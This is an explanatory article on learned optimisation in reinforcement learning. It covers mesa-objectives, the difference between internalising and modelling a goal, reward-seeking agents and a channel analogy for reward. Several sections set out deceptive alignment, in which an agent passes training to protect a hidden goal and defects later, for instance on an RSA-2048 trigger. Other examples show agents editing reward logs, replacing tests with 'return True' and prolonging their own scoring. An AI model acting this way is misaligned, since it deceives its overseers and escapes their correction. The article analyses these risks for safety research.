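# Internalising or modelling the base objective: whether a trained agent cares about its goal or its reward signal

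## Reward, training and learned goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. Each time the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. The designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, and after enough rounds the agent usually scores well.

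An agent that scores well may have adopted the designers' goal as its own, or it may have learned how rewards come about and be pursuing them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this distinction. In its terms, training *internalises* an objective when it reshapes the agent's own objective until the two robustly agree. An agent *models* an objective when its beliefs about the world include information about that objective, whatever the agent itself is trying to achieve.

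### A coding agent and its score

A coding agent is a language model that receives a programming problem and writes a program to solve it. In training, automated tests commonly check the program, and the agent gets reward 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from such tests as a standard way to make language models better at code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek built its reward for competition programming the same way, using a compiler to check answers against predefined test cases.

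The *intended goal* is what the designers want, in this case working software. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the agent did into a number, such as 1 if the tests pass. The *reward signal* is the number that training records and uses, here the 1 in the log. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes much the same distinctions, with separate symbols for the intended reward function, the reward function and the reward at a given time.

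Any of these can diverge from the others. Tests check finitely many cases, so a program can pass them all and still crash on an untested input. Giving partial credit does not obviously help. Li and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of tests passed, and found that partial credit can reinforce programs that use brute force or overfit the given tests, while penalising nearly correct ones that need a small fix. In their main comparison, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the model trained with all-or-nothing reward solved 40.6% of held-out problems on the first try, and the one trained with partial credit solved 40.9%. On 97% of the 3,521 training problems, the two trained models either both found a solution or both failed. These results measure skill and leave open what either model was aiming at, but they show that a change in the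 reward function may have little effect on performance.

The reward signal can differ from the reward function once someone turns the rule into code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a short teaching version of such code. It saves the agent's program and the tests in a temporary folder, starts the test runner as a separate process, and returns 1.0 if that process ends with exit code 0, the usual sign of success. If three seconds pass first, it returns 0.0. A correct but slow program is therefore logged as 0, and a program that ended the process with exit code 0 before any test ran would be logged as 1. A comment in the code warns that a production system needs a hardened sandbox and a security review. The tests, the runner, the time limit and the log are all part of the *reward process*, which is everything that produces and delivers the reward signal.

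### How a score changes the agent

An agent's *policy* is its mapping from what it observes to what it does. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine those probabilities, and training changes the parameters.

The usual method for the coding agent descends from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Let the agent make an attempt and score it. If the score beats a reference level, shift the parameters so that the whole attempt becomes more likely; if it falls short, shift them the other way. This is a policy-gradient update, and in symbols it reads:

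θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log π(τ)

- θ stands for the parameters, and the arrow means "replace the old value with the new one".
- τ is the record of one attempt, here the program as the agent wrote it, piece by piece.
- π(τ) is the probability that the policy, with its present parameters, produces that attempt.
- ∇log π(τ) is a gradient: the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.
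- R is the reward signal for the attempt.
- b is the baseline, the reference level for the score.
- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected reward, which training is supposed to raise. The expected reward is the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over every attempt the agent could make, so its gradient is the sum of R(τ)∇π(τ). Since ∇π(τ) equals π(τ)∇log π(τ), the gradient is also the average of R(τ)∇log π(τ) over attempts that the policy itself generates. A sample of attempts is therefore enough to estimate it, without knowing the reward for programs the agent never wrote. Subtracting b from R(τ) does not change the average as long as b does not depend on the attempt, because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to 0. Williams proved that updates of this form never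 point away from higher expected reward on average, though a single update can.

Suppose the agent writes 16 programs for one problem and 4 of them pass. One baseline that Li and colleagues use for b is the average reward of the other 15 programs. For a program that passed, b is 3/15, or 0.2, so R − b is 0.8. For a program that failed, b is 4/15, so R − b is about −0.27. Training makes the four passing programs more likely and the twelve failing ones less likely. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, R − b is 0 for every program and the parameters don't change. The DeepSeek model also learned from groups of 16, but its formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, learned from 512 answers a step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers.

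The reward R is used to update the policy, but it need not be one of the policy's inputs. In Williams's set-up, the network receives an input and produces an output, and only then is the reinforcement value sent to the network's units, which use it to change their weights. An online essay, *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, illustrates the point with dogs. People tend to picture a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The essay instead describes a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. This eventually produces dogs that sit on command, even though none of the dogs has ever been given a biscuit.

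The essay also infers that such a model will not learn the goal "get more reward", because it never sees any reward. The mechanics of training alone do not establish this. A designer can include earlier rewards in the agent's observations. A language model that has read about reinforcement learning, or that finds the test files in its working folder, can also form beliefs about its reward without ever receiving it.

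### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

To say what a trained system wants, we need a way to tell when it wants anything. Hubinger and colleagues start by defining an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

The training algorithm fits this description because it searches through possible settings of θ. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*, and they call the criterion by which it selects among systems the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally expected reward, so it differs from the intended goal. Strictly speaking, the update uses the number recorded in the log, so where the reward function and the reward signal disagree, selection depends on the signal.

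The trained network may also be an optimiser. A coding agent might consider several candidate programs, predict how each would perform, and submit the one it rates best by some internal standard. It would then be a *mesa-optimiser* (Hubinger and colleagues take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the internal standard would be its *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the reward function but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard the base optimiser found that produced good scores in training.

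A trained system need not be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, because its designer did that. They also compare training with evolution, which to a first approximation selects organisms for genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, run on heuristics that selection has already tuned. Humans do pursue goals, but those goals can conflict with genetic fitness, as when people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this analogy evocative and say that it would not survive intense scrutiny. A coding agent could be like the plant, with a large stock of habits about which error calls for which fix and no internal objective.

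Outputs alone do not establish whether the agent searches, because search is part of its internal workings. Models that reason in text are a partial exception. A reader can see them list candidate fixes and choose one, though the text may not reveal the standard they used to choose.

Training can miss the intended goal in two ways. If the tests fail to capture what working software requires, the base objective differs from what the designers intended, and closing that gap is the problem of *outer alignment*. Even if the tests are excellent, the agent may rank its options by something other than expected reward. Its mesa-objective then differs from the base objective, and closing that gap is the problem of *inner alignment*.

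An agent can score well in training even if its learned goal differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a door or for a red object.

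### Two meanings of "RL agent"

The phrase "RL agent" has two meanings, and people switch between them without noticing. It can mean an agent *trained by* reinforcement learning, which is a policy whose parameters were set by updates like the one above. It can also mean an agent *built to maximise* a reward that it observes or predicts, by working out which actions will bring the most. The coding agent is an RL agent in the first sense, and whether it is also one in the second is an empirical question.

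The usual language of reinforcement learning makes it easy to confuse what the training algorithm does with what the trained policy does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". That is a fair description of the training algorithm and the policy taken together, but it could be false of a finished policy whose parameters no longer change. Abel and colleagues also complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, which may partly explain why the ambiguity has lasted.

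The reward hypothesis, a much-quoted principle of reinforcement learning, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a "received" signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that "received" can be read in two ways. The reward might be part of what the agent observes, or computable from it, or an outside observer might supply the reward as an additional signal. The paper connects the second reading with the common situation in which the preferences belong to a designer and the learner is a separate system. The coding agent is in this situation, since the preference for working software is the designers' to begin with. Whether the agent comes to share that preference depends on training.

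Many disputes depend on this distinction. Consider the claim that an RL agent will seize control of its own reward if it gets the chance. If "RL agent" means an agent that maximises observed reward, the claim is close to true by construction, provided the agent can foresee that seizing control would increase its reward. If it means any agent trained with reinforcement learning, the claim is a prediction about what the agent learned. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential sceptical essay, denies that such agents will come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Two people can argue about the claim at length while one means the reward-maximiser and the other means the trained policy.

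Suppose the coding agent ends up wanting something, in the thin sense that it picks its actions by how well they bring that thing about. It might want working software, programs that pass the tests, or the logged 1. On a training problem with sound tests and a log that no program can alter, an agent with any of these goals would write a correct program and earn R = 1, so the base optimiser could not use expected reward to choose among the goals.

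They behave differently only in other circumstances. When the tests miss a bug, an agent that wants working software fixes it anyway, while one that wants passing tests has no reason to. When the log can be edited, an agent that wants the logged 1 can enter it directly and not work on the program at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that does what its developer intends as typically "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one that does what the grader rewards, until the model comes to believe that the developer and grader prefer different things. If all three agents can behave alike throughout training, what determines which one training produces?

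## Internalising and modelling the base objective

Information about the base objective can shape a trained agent's goals or become part of its beliefs about the world. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues build section 4 of their paper on this distinction, which they credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Hubinger and colleagues call an agent *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective still agrees with the base objective on inputs unlike those in training. An agent is *pseudo-aligned* if the two objectives agree on past training data but differ elsewhere, as with the agent that heads for red things instead of doors. An agent has internalised the base objective only if it is robustly aligned, whereas an agent that models the base objective could be either.

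### Knowing about reward and caring about it

It is easy to slide from "the agent understands how it earns reward" to "the agent wants reward". To see what the slide leaves out, take an idealised agent that chooses whichever action a has the highest value of

Σ P(w | a) U(w)

Here w ranges over possible outcomes, P(w | a) is the probability the agent gives to w if it takes action a, and U(w) is the number its objective assigns to w. P includes all the agent's beliefs about tests, graders and logs, while U represents what it cares about.

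Suppose the coding agent can submit one of two programs. One is a careful fix, which the agent gives a 0.90 chance of working and the same chance of passing the tests. The other is a shortcut that returns the answers the tests check for, which the agent gives a 0.05 chance of working and a 0.99 chance of passing. If U is 1 for working software and 0 otherwise, the agent submits the fix, because 0.90 is higher than 0.05. If U is 1 for passed tests and 0 otherwise, it submits the shortcut, because 0.99 is higher than 0.90. P is the same in both cases and includes an accurate model of how reward comes about.

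The agent that wants working software may also study the tests closely, since they help it catch its bugs. So a model's ability to describe its grader in detail is evidence about P, but showing that it wants a high grade requires further evidence about U.

Real networks may not divide so neatly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, said he expected that a network that searches must somewhere generate options and select among them. But he called any account of how its parameters divide up this work speculation, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how neural networks decompose into parts. He added that the parts may overlap, since a single neuron can encode many concepts.

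### Two routes into the agent

Hubinger and colleagues link internalising and modelling to two routes by which information about the base objective reaches an agent. The first is the base optimiser, whose updates gradually make the agent's parameters reflect what scores well. The second is the agent's inputs while it runs. For example, a coding agent might open a file that explains how its work will be graded. The paper's own example is an agent that forecasts technology stocks and receives data on current AI methods, from which it could work out its own situation. An advanced agent might also ask why it keeps getting these particular tasks, or notice that it seems well designed for some purpose.

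In a reply to a question under the online version, one author combined the two routes with the two kinds of alignment. If information about the base objective came through the optimiser, the agent is either robustly aligned by internalisation or pseudo-aligned in the ordinary way. If it came through the input, the agent is either deceptive or, in what the author calls "the weird case", tries to find out the base objective because it actually wants to fulfil it.

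A footnote in the paper gives a reason not to rely on the grid. Information can arrive through optimisation without becoming part of the mesa-objective. It might instead become part of the agent's expectations about which tasks it will get. For example, the coding agent could learn from thousands of updates that hidden tests usually include an empty list. That is a belief about tests, which an agent with any goal could use. Hubinger and colleagues say elsewhere in the section that updates might build up a model of the base objective in the same way, since each small piece of information raises the score a little.

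The routes are even harder to tell apart in language models. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger counts a large text corpus as part of a model's input data, but a model remembers what it read about software testing only because earlier training updates for predicting text changed its parameters. Whether an agent has internalised a piece of information therefore depends only on which part of the agent the information ended up in, not on how it got there.

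### Three agents that satisfy the same objective

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training is long and varied enough, an agent whose behaviour becomes optimal must have learned the base objective somehow. They identify three ways this can happen. Hubinger later explained them in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In it, God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it hard. Blaise Pascal cares about other things, but he follows it exactly to stay out of hell.

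A coding agent of the first kind is *internally aligned*, meaning that its parameters encode what counts as working software. It prefers programs that meet the specification, handle odd inputs and don't crash, and no document it reads gives it a reason to prefer anything else. If the designers later want something different, they have to retrain it.

Luther's counterpart is *corrigibly aligned*. Its objective is something like "whatever the designers want from this program", and its world model supplies the details of what they want. Hubinger and colleagues describe this objective as one that "points to" information in the world model. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell can contain the number 40 or a reference to another cell that currently holds 40, and both display the same value until somebody edits the other cell. When the corrigible agent learns that the designers now prefer readable code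 to fast code, its behaviour changes without any update to its parameters.

An internally aligned agent's goal also refers to things outside the network, as a gold-coin detector refers to coins. This agent differs from one whose goal points to its model of the base objective in where the goal is specified and whether that specification changes when the agent's beliefs do.

Hubinger's talk describes how a pointer could form. An agent in a video game starts with a crude internal coin detector, which steers it towards coins most of the time. Meanwhile its world model acquires a better concept of a coin, because planning how to reach coins requires one. On the examples that fool the detector, choosing by the world model's concept scores higher. Updates therefore strengthen a circuit that consults the concept, and the detector's influence fades. Hubinger thinks this could happen gradually. (A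 pointer may also take less space than a full copy, which bears on which agent training is likely to find.)

The agent that resembles Pascal is *deceptively aligned*. Suppose it wants as much software as possible to depend on a particular library. If it forced the library into every program, the programs would fail tests, and the resulting updates might remove the preference. So the agent writes ordinary programs that pass and waits for a chance to promote the library. It has a model of the base objective, perhaps a very good one, and uses that model to protect a different objective.

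### How deceptive alignment would work

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a robot on a grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Only the first two of the five episodes are training, and the robot knows this. If it goes to B during training, an update replaces its objective with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

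Hiding which episode the robot is in would weaken this strategy but would not remove the reason to defect. Suppose the robot goes to B with the same probability p each time. Its expected number of visits to B is then 5p − 7p² + 3p³, which is highest at p = 5/9. A robot that cannot tell training from deployment would therefore serve its own objective best by gambling on B slightly more than half the time.

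The paper lists three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it matters to the agent what its modified successor will do.
- The agent must model the fact that training selects for some base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
- The agent must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, whether because training ends or because of something the agent does.

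A commenter on the online version questioned the last condition. The commenter argued that an agent under permanent supervision might pretend to pursue the base objective because doing so kept it running longer, even if it could never pursue its own objective freely. One of the authors replied that this depends on whether the agent cares about its own survival. The author added that the condition mostly determines whether a deceptive agent will ever defect, and that an agent could be deceptive even if the condition is not met.

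The requirement that the objective extend across updates is harder to explain. An update responds to what happened in past episodes, so it is unclear how it could instil a concern for later ones. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, called this the least plausible part of the story. Hubinger replied that it depends on how the objective generalises. If an agent has learned to seek red things and then discovers that future episodes will contain more of them, he thinks it will by default want those too, because ignoring them would take an extra distinction that nothing in training encouraged. This is a judgement about which generalisation is simpler, and someone with a different sense of simplicity could reject it.

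Once an agent is fully deceptive, training has much less influence on its objective, because updates depend on the agent's outputs and their scores, and a deceptive agent's outputs match those of an aligned one. Hubinger and colleagues say that the objective may then "crystallise", after which little would alter it except random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster computation. Training can still correct an agent that makes mistakes about when to defect or tries to serve both objectives at once.

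Testing an agent in unusual situations is of limited help. In an example from Christiano, the agent waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The trainers cannot create this situation in a test, because finding the factors takes more computing power than they have. The agent can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

An agent can also become deceptive without any change to its objective. In the post *more variations on pseudo alignment*, Hubinger describes an agent with the wrong objective that behaves well only because it has not worked out that deception would serve it. He calls this *suboptimality deceptive alignment*. Suppose the coding agent with the favourite library wrongly believes that nothing it does now affects later updates. Correcting that belief, perhaps with a single document it reads after release, could make it deceptive.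 A commenter doubted that this is as dangerous as it sounds, because people would still be monitoring the system, and an agent new to deception would probably be bad at it and get caught while the stakes were small. Hubinger replied that ignorance of deception is only one possible cause. The agent might have thought that deception would fail, or that its objective already matched the designers'.

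### When the pointer lands on reward

A pointer can pick out the wrong thing. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses Hubinger's analogy of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. With this rule, the duckling doesn't need a detailed inborn description of a mother, but the rule fails if a human raises the duckling. A trained model's pointer might pick out what a certain person says, what whoever sits in a certain chair says, or what a certain computer stores.

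The 2019 paper treated corrigible alignment as a form of robust alignment. Hubinger revised this in *More variations on pseudo alignment*, so that corrigible alignment covers any agent with some sort of pointer to the base objective. He calls the bad cases *corrigible pseudo-alignment*, where the pointer is to a proxy that stops matching the base objective when circumstances change.

The *reward-seeker* belongs in this category. It values reward for its own sake, and if it had to choose between getting reward and doing the task, it would choose reward. Like the corrigible agent, it uses its world model to find out what to pursue, but its pointer refers to the reward process, for example the number in the log.

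Whether an agent that pursues its recorded reward is misaligned depends on which objective it is compared with. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is expected reward, so the agent is aligned with the criterion that selected it, even when it edits the reward log. Relative to the intended goal of making working software, the same agent is pseudo-aligned, because it makes working software only when that increases its recorded reward. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this difference when they defined corrigible alignment relative to the base objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions".

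At one of Hubinger's talks, someone asked whether the reward signal might be easy to point to. He said it might be, but he thought a model was unlikely to literally care about it. "The reward signal" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and either is usually complicated to specify in terms of the agent's surroundings. He expected the simplest pointers to point to something more like humans. He also assumed that training would include cases that separate the reward signal from the human instructions, for instance by changing the stored bits while the instructions stay the same.

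This last assumption has a limit, because training can discourage an agent from pursuing any score except the one that the update uses. Designers can plant a false score and penalise an agent for pursuing it, but only because the update uses a different score.

Reward-seekers and deceptive agents are easy to confuse because both study the reward process and try to score well. The deceptive agent seeks reward only to keep its objective intact, while the reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake. The reward-seeker may care about nothing beyond the current episode, and so have no long-term plan to hide. An analogy in the same talk, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, imagines a child who must hire someone to run an inherited company. The applicants include saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want the company to look healthy to its owner, and schemers, who want control for their own purposes.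 The reward-seeker is closest to the sycophant, and the deceptive agent is the schemer.

The table compares four versions of the coding agent under three changes in what they know or can do. In the first column of changes, the tests stay the same.

| Coding agent | Learns that the designers now want readable code | Can edit the log unnoticed during training | Learns that scores still go into the log but no longer lead to updates |
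|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned: its parameters spell out "working software" | Carries on as before | Has no reason to edit it | Carries on as before |
| Corrigibly aligned: its pointer goes to what the designers want | Writes readable code | Has no reason to edit it | Carries on as before |
| Reward-seeker: its pointer goes to the logged number | Carries on, because the score is the same | Edits it | Still pursues the score |
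| Deceptively aligned: it wants its favourite library everywhere | Carries on, because the tests still decide the updates | Edits it if that best protects its objective | Starts adding the library |

These predictions apply to idealised agents with clear beliefs and a single objective. They still suggest experiments, such as showing an agent its reward during training and then changing what it sees.

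### How to tell a pointer from a copy

A commenter on *more variations on pseudo alignment* found the phrase "point to" vague and proposed a test case, a model of 10 billion bits. Flipping a certain 100 of them would leave the model just as capable but make it maximise something far from the base objective. The commenter asked whether this model could have internalised the base objective or must have been modelling it.

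The example seems to suggest a pointer, because 100 bits are enough for an address but presumably far too few for a complete description of working software. A hundred bits can distinguish about 10³⁰ items, far more than the number of concepts a 10-billion-bit model could hold. Changing the address would direct the same planning ability at a different target.

But a small edit can also redirect a goal that the parameters spell out in full. On AXRP, Filan put a similar puzzle to Hubinger, describing a badly written maze program whose "utility" is the length of the path and whose "maximiser" minimises, so that it finds the shortest route. Replacing that one function with a true maximiser makes the program find the longest route, although the definition of path length has not changed. A flipped sign inside an internally aligned agent could redirect it in the same way. There are also about 10⁸⁴²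 ways to pick 100 bits out of 10 billion, so the existence of one that redirects the model is weak evidence about how the model normally stores its goal.

The answer to the commenter's question is yes, at least in principle, and counting bits will not distinguish the cases. Changing the agent's beliefs without changing its parameters is more informative. If credible news about what the designers want changes what the agent ultimately pursues, its objective contains a pointer. If the news changes only its methods, the objective lies elsewhere, which is why the deceptive agent needs the further check in the table's last column.

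Even by this standard, most useful agents will mix internalising and modelling. A coding agent has to read each problem to learn which program to write, so part of its goal always comes from the input. Its parameters might encode only the requirement that programs should not crash, with the rest of the goal coming from the client's request. Internalisation is then a matter of degree, and one has to ask which parts of the goal could change if the agent's beliefs changed.

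### Whether the two objectives can agree at all

Internalisation requires the mesa-objective to agree with the base objective. The post *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* raises the more basic objection that this requirement is meaningless as stated.

Let S be the set of systems that the base optimiser could select. The base objective is a function, f, that gives each system in S a number. A mesa-optimiser searches a different set, Σ, of its own options and ranks them with its own function, g. For the coding agent, f evaluates entire agents and g evaluates candidate programs. Asking whether f and g agree is like asking whether a ranking of chefs agrees with a ranking of dishes. The post concludes that it is misleading to speak of a "gap" between the objectives that a clever idea might close. On this view, any trained system that optimises pursues an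 objective that nobody explicitly designed. The post allows that one could define a comparison case by case, or for a restricted class of base objectives.

One reply gives the example of two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each uses its preferences to search over its own actions, so by the post's reasoning their preferences could not conflict. But they do conflict, because both robots act on the same world. The reply suggests describing each robot by a utility function over states of the world. These functions are part of our abstract description of the robots, and the reply argues that it is fine to use an abstraction where it is valid. In the coding agent's case, "the customer's software crashes" is a state of the world that we can rank under both the designers' goal and the agent's.

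Another reply builds the bridge explicitly. Let x be a programming problem, ν the distribution of problems in training, and m(x) the program that agent m writes for x. Let u\*(x)(o) be the reward for program o on problem x. Then

f(m) = E[u\*(x)(m(x))], with x drawn from ν

An agent's score is the average score of its programs. This turns a ranking of agents into a ranking of programs for each problem. The reply also assumes a map from the agent's internal options to finished programs. The agent's value for a program, u_m(x)(o), is then the highest value that g assigns, on problem x, to any option leading to that program. Both u\* and u_m rank programs, so we can measure how much they differ. It is safer to compare the orderings than the raw numbers, because an agent might rate its favourite program at 7 where the reward function gives it 1.

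A different reply avoids the translation by asking whether f would increase if the agent kept its search procedure but had some other objective g′ in place of g. The agent with g and the agent with g′ are both whole systems, so f can rank them directly. If the agent with g′ does better, g was not fully aligned with f. This reply rests on the acknowledged assumption that how the agent searches can be cleanly separated from what it searches for.

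Another commenter asks about an agent with a table of action values for a world with only three states. If the agent is trained until the table stops changing, in what sense has it failed to learn its base objective? That seems a fair answer to the post for a closed world in which training visits every state.

The type objection therefore shows that the original definition was incomplete, not that agreement is impossible. The repaired version still leaves a difficulty, because f averages over training problems and so does not depend on the values u\* takes on other problems. Robust alignment is about those other problems. To say whether an agent agrees with the base objective on them, someone has to extend u\* beyond the training data, and the extension could follow the designers' goal, the rule in the tests or the number in the log. An agent that agrees with one of these on a new problem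 may disagree with the other two.

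## Reward as a message, a code and a channel

The designers' goal, the rule in the tests and the number in the log are stages in getting information from people into a machine. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, offers an analogy for these stages. The analogy makes it easier to say which stage an agent cares about, and the theory describes mathematical limits on how much information about the goal can reach the machine.

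### Shannon's communication system

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided a communication system into five parts. An *information source*, such as the sender of a telegram, produces a message. A *transmitter* turns the message into a signal, which for a telegram consists of dots, dashes and spaces. The signal travels over a *channel*, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, where noise may alter it. A *receiver* ordinarily reverses the transmitter's operation to reconstruct the message for its *destination*, the person or thing it is meant for.

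The transmitter follows a *code*, which *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) defines as a mapping from one set of symbols to another. Telegraph code saves time by mapping the common letter E to a single dot and rare letters such as Q to longer sequences.

Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He focused on the fact that the sender selects each message from a set of possible ones, and the system has to work for any of them. He measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols conveys 5 bits per symbol, because 2⁵ = 32. At n symbols a second, its *capacity*, the most it can carry, is 5n bits a second, whether or not the sender uses all of it.

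### The parts of the system in training

When an agent is trained by reward, the message is the intended goal, the code is the reward function, and the channel is the physical and software path that delivers the reward value to the agent.

| Part | Telegram | Training the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The sender | The designers |
| Message | "Arriving Tuesday" | The intended goal, working software |
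| Code | Telegraph code | The reward function, which gives 1 to a program that passes the tests |
| Channel | The wire | The exit code, the log and the software between them |
| Noise | Static on the line | A busy server that makes a correct program time out |
| Receiver | The operator who turns dots and dashes back into letters | The training algorithm, which turns scores into changes to the parameters |
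| Destination | The addressee | The trained agent |

The terms help to locate faults. If the tests never try an empty list, the fault is in the code, even if the log is reliable. If a busy server makes a correct program time out, the fault is noise in the channel.

Strictly speaking, a code assigns a codeword to every message that the source might have sent. Designers who wanted the fastest possible programs, for example, would have written different tests. The code is therefore the designers' whole method of turning goals into scoring rules, and a single reward function is the codeword for one goal.

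Some work on language models uses "channel" in a different sense. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) treats the model as a channel from prompts to answers, and maximises reward under a limit on how much information passes through it. The analogy in this section is about the designers' goal rather than the user's prompt.

### Caring about the message, the code or the channel

A coding agent that cares about the message wants working software. If the designers stopped scoring its work, it would lose nothing it values, as long as it could keep writing good programs.

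An agent that cares about the code wants its programs to satisfy the scoring rule. Whether it would tamper with the tests depends on how its objective specifies that rule. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, mentions a coding task in which an agent can score highly by replacing the unit tests with "return True". If the agent's parameters specify the original tests, it gains nothing from the replacement, because a bad program still fails those tests. But replacing the tests does achieve the agent's objective if that objective refers to whatever the test file contains.

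An agent that cares about the channel wants the 1 to arrive, whatever the 1 stands for and whichever rule produced it. This agent is the reward-seeker, and it can have a reason to want the transmission to continue. Similarly, someone who enjoys getting telegrams will want more of them even after learning that the ship they were waiting for is in port.

Suppose the agent values the total number of 1s in the log and earns one every round, and that after each round there is a 1% chance that the designers end the scoring for good. It can expect 100 rewards in all. If it could lower that chance to 0.1%, it could expect 1,000, even if its programs got no better. Because it values reward over time, it has a reason to prolong the scoring. An agent that wants working software has no such reason, unless the scores improve its programs or keep it in use. An agent that cares only about the number for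 its present attempt has no such reason either.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) similarly distinguishes the "message", which is the reward the agent receives, from its "referent", which is whatever in the world the reward is supposed to indicate. This section uses "message" for the other side of that distinction. A parallel argument about written labels is that an agent learning to predict what people type about the world will predict it most accurately by treating it as the output of a keyboard.

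### How much of the goal can get through

Let G be the intended goal, R the record of training, and θ the finished parameters. R includes the problems and the agent's programs as well as the scores, since a 1 tells you little without the program that earned it. Treat G as uncertain, because the designers might have wanted any of several things. Its entropy, H(G), measures that uncertainty in bits:

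H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g. Write H(G | R) for the average uncertainty that remains once somebody has seen R. The *mutual information* between the goal and the record is the reduction:

I(G;R) = H(G) − H(G | R)

Now suppose that θ depends on G only through R, so that the designers' wishes affect the parameters only by affecting the training record. Then

I(G;θ) ≤ I(G;R)

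This is the *data-processing inequality*. The parameters cannot contain more information about the goal than the training record did.

To prove it, count the information that R and θ together give about G, starting with either one:

I(G;R) + I(G;θ | R) = I(G;θ) + I(G;R | θ)

The term I(G;θ | R) is the information θ adds about G once R is known, and by assumption it is 0. The last term cannot be negative, so I(G;θ) is at most I(G;R).

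For example, the designers may or may not want programs to handle empty input, and may or may not want them to be readable. If all four combinations are equally likely, H(G) is 2 bits. If the tests cover empty input and nothing in the record reflects the designers' wishes about readability, R carries at most 1 bit about G, and no amount of training on R can put the other bit into θ. Noise lowers the figure further. A score that should show the wish about empty input, but is wrong at random one time in ten, carries about 0.53 bits. Three independent scores carry about 0.86 bits, and further scores bring the total closer to 1 but never above it.

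The agent might still write readable programs, perhaps out of habit. The inequality only implies that it would have been just as likely to write them if the designers had not cared.

Language models complicate the assumption about θ, because they have already learned from human writing that contains a lot of information about what people want from software. The inequality still holds if R includes that text, or if we take the text as given and count only the information the reward adds.

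Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a closely related bound. In their model, a designer has a true reward function r\* and encodes information about it in a message of k bits. The agent uses this message alone to construct a proxy reward function r̂. They show that

k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

A proxy that shares a million bits with the true reward function therefore requires a message of at least a million bits. If the message's length may vary with r\*, the bound applies to its average length and is about 21 bits weaker in this example. Marklund and colleagues argue that, under their conditions, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would take impractically many bits. Their model assumes that the agent maximises r̂, but the inequality for θ does not require the agent to maximise anything.

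Reward is also a fairly narrow channel. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most 1 bit. At that rate, the 5.3 million or so scores that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have carried at most two-thirds of a megabyte.

Even that may overstate what they reveal about the goal. Someone who knew the tests and had unlimited computing time could work out any program's score in advance, so the score would give them no information. It could still help a network, which can't do this, become a better programmer. Shannon's measure leaves out this kind of learning because it doesn't count the work of computing what follows from known facts. A network can therefore gain a lot of skill even when I(G;R) is small.

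### What the inequality leaves open

The bound limits what the agent can learn about G from training, but it does not determine what the agent will want. Suppose one agent maximises r\* and another maximises −r\*, and so prefers whatever the designers like least. Flipping the sign turns either objective into the other, so both contain the same number of bits about the designers' preferences. Marklund and colleagues mention the −r\* agent as typically much worse than the catastrophes they study.

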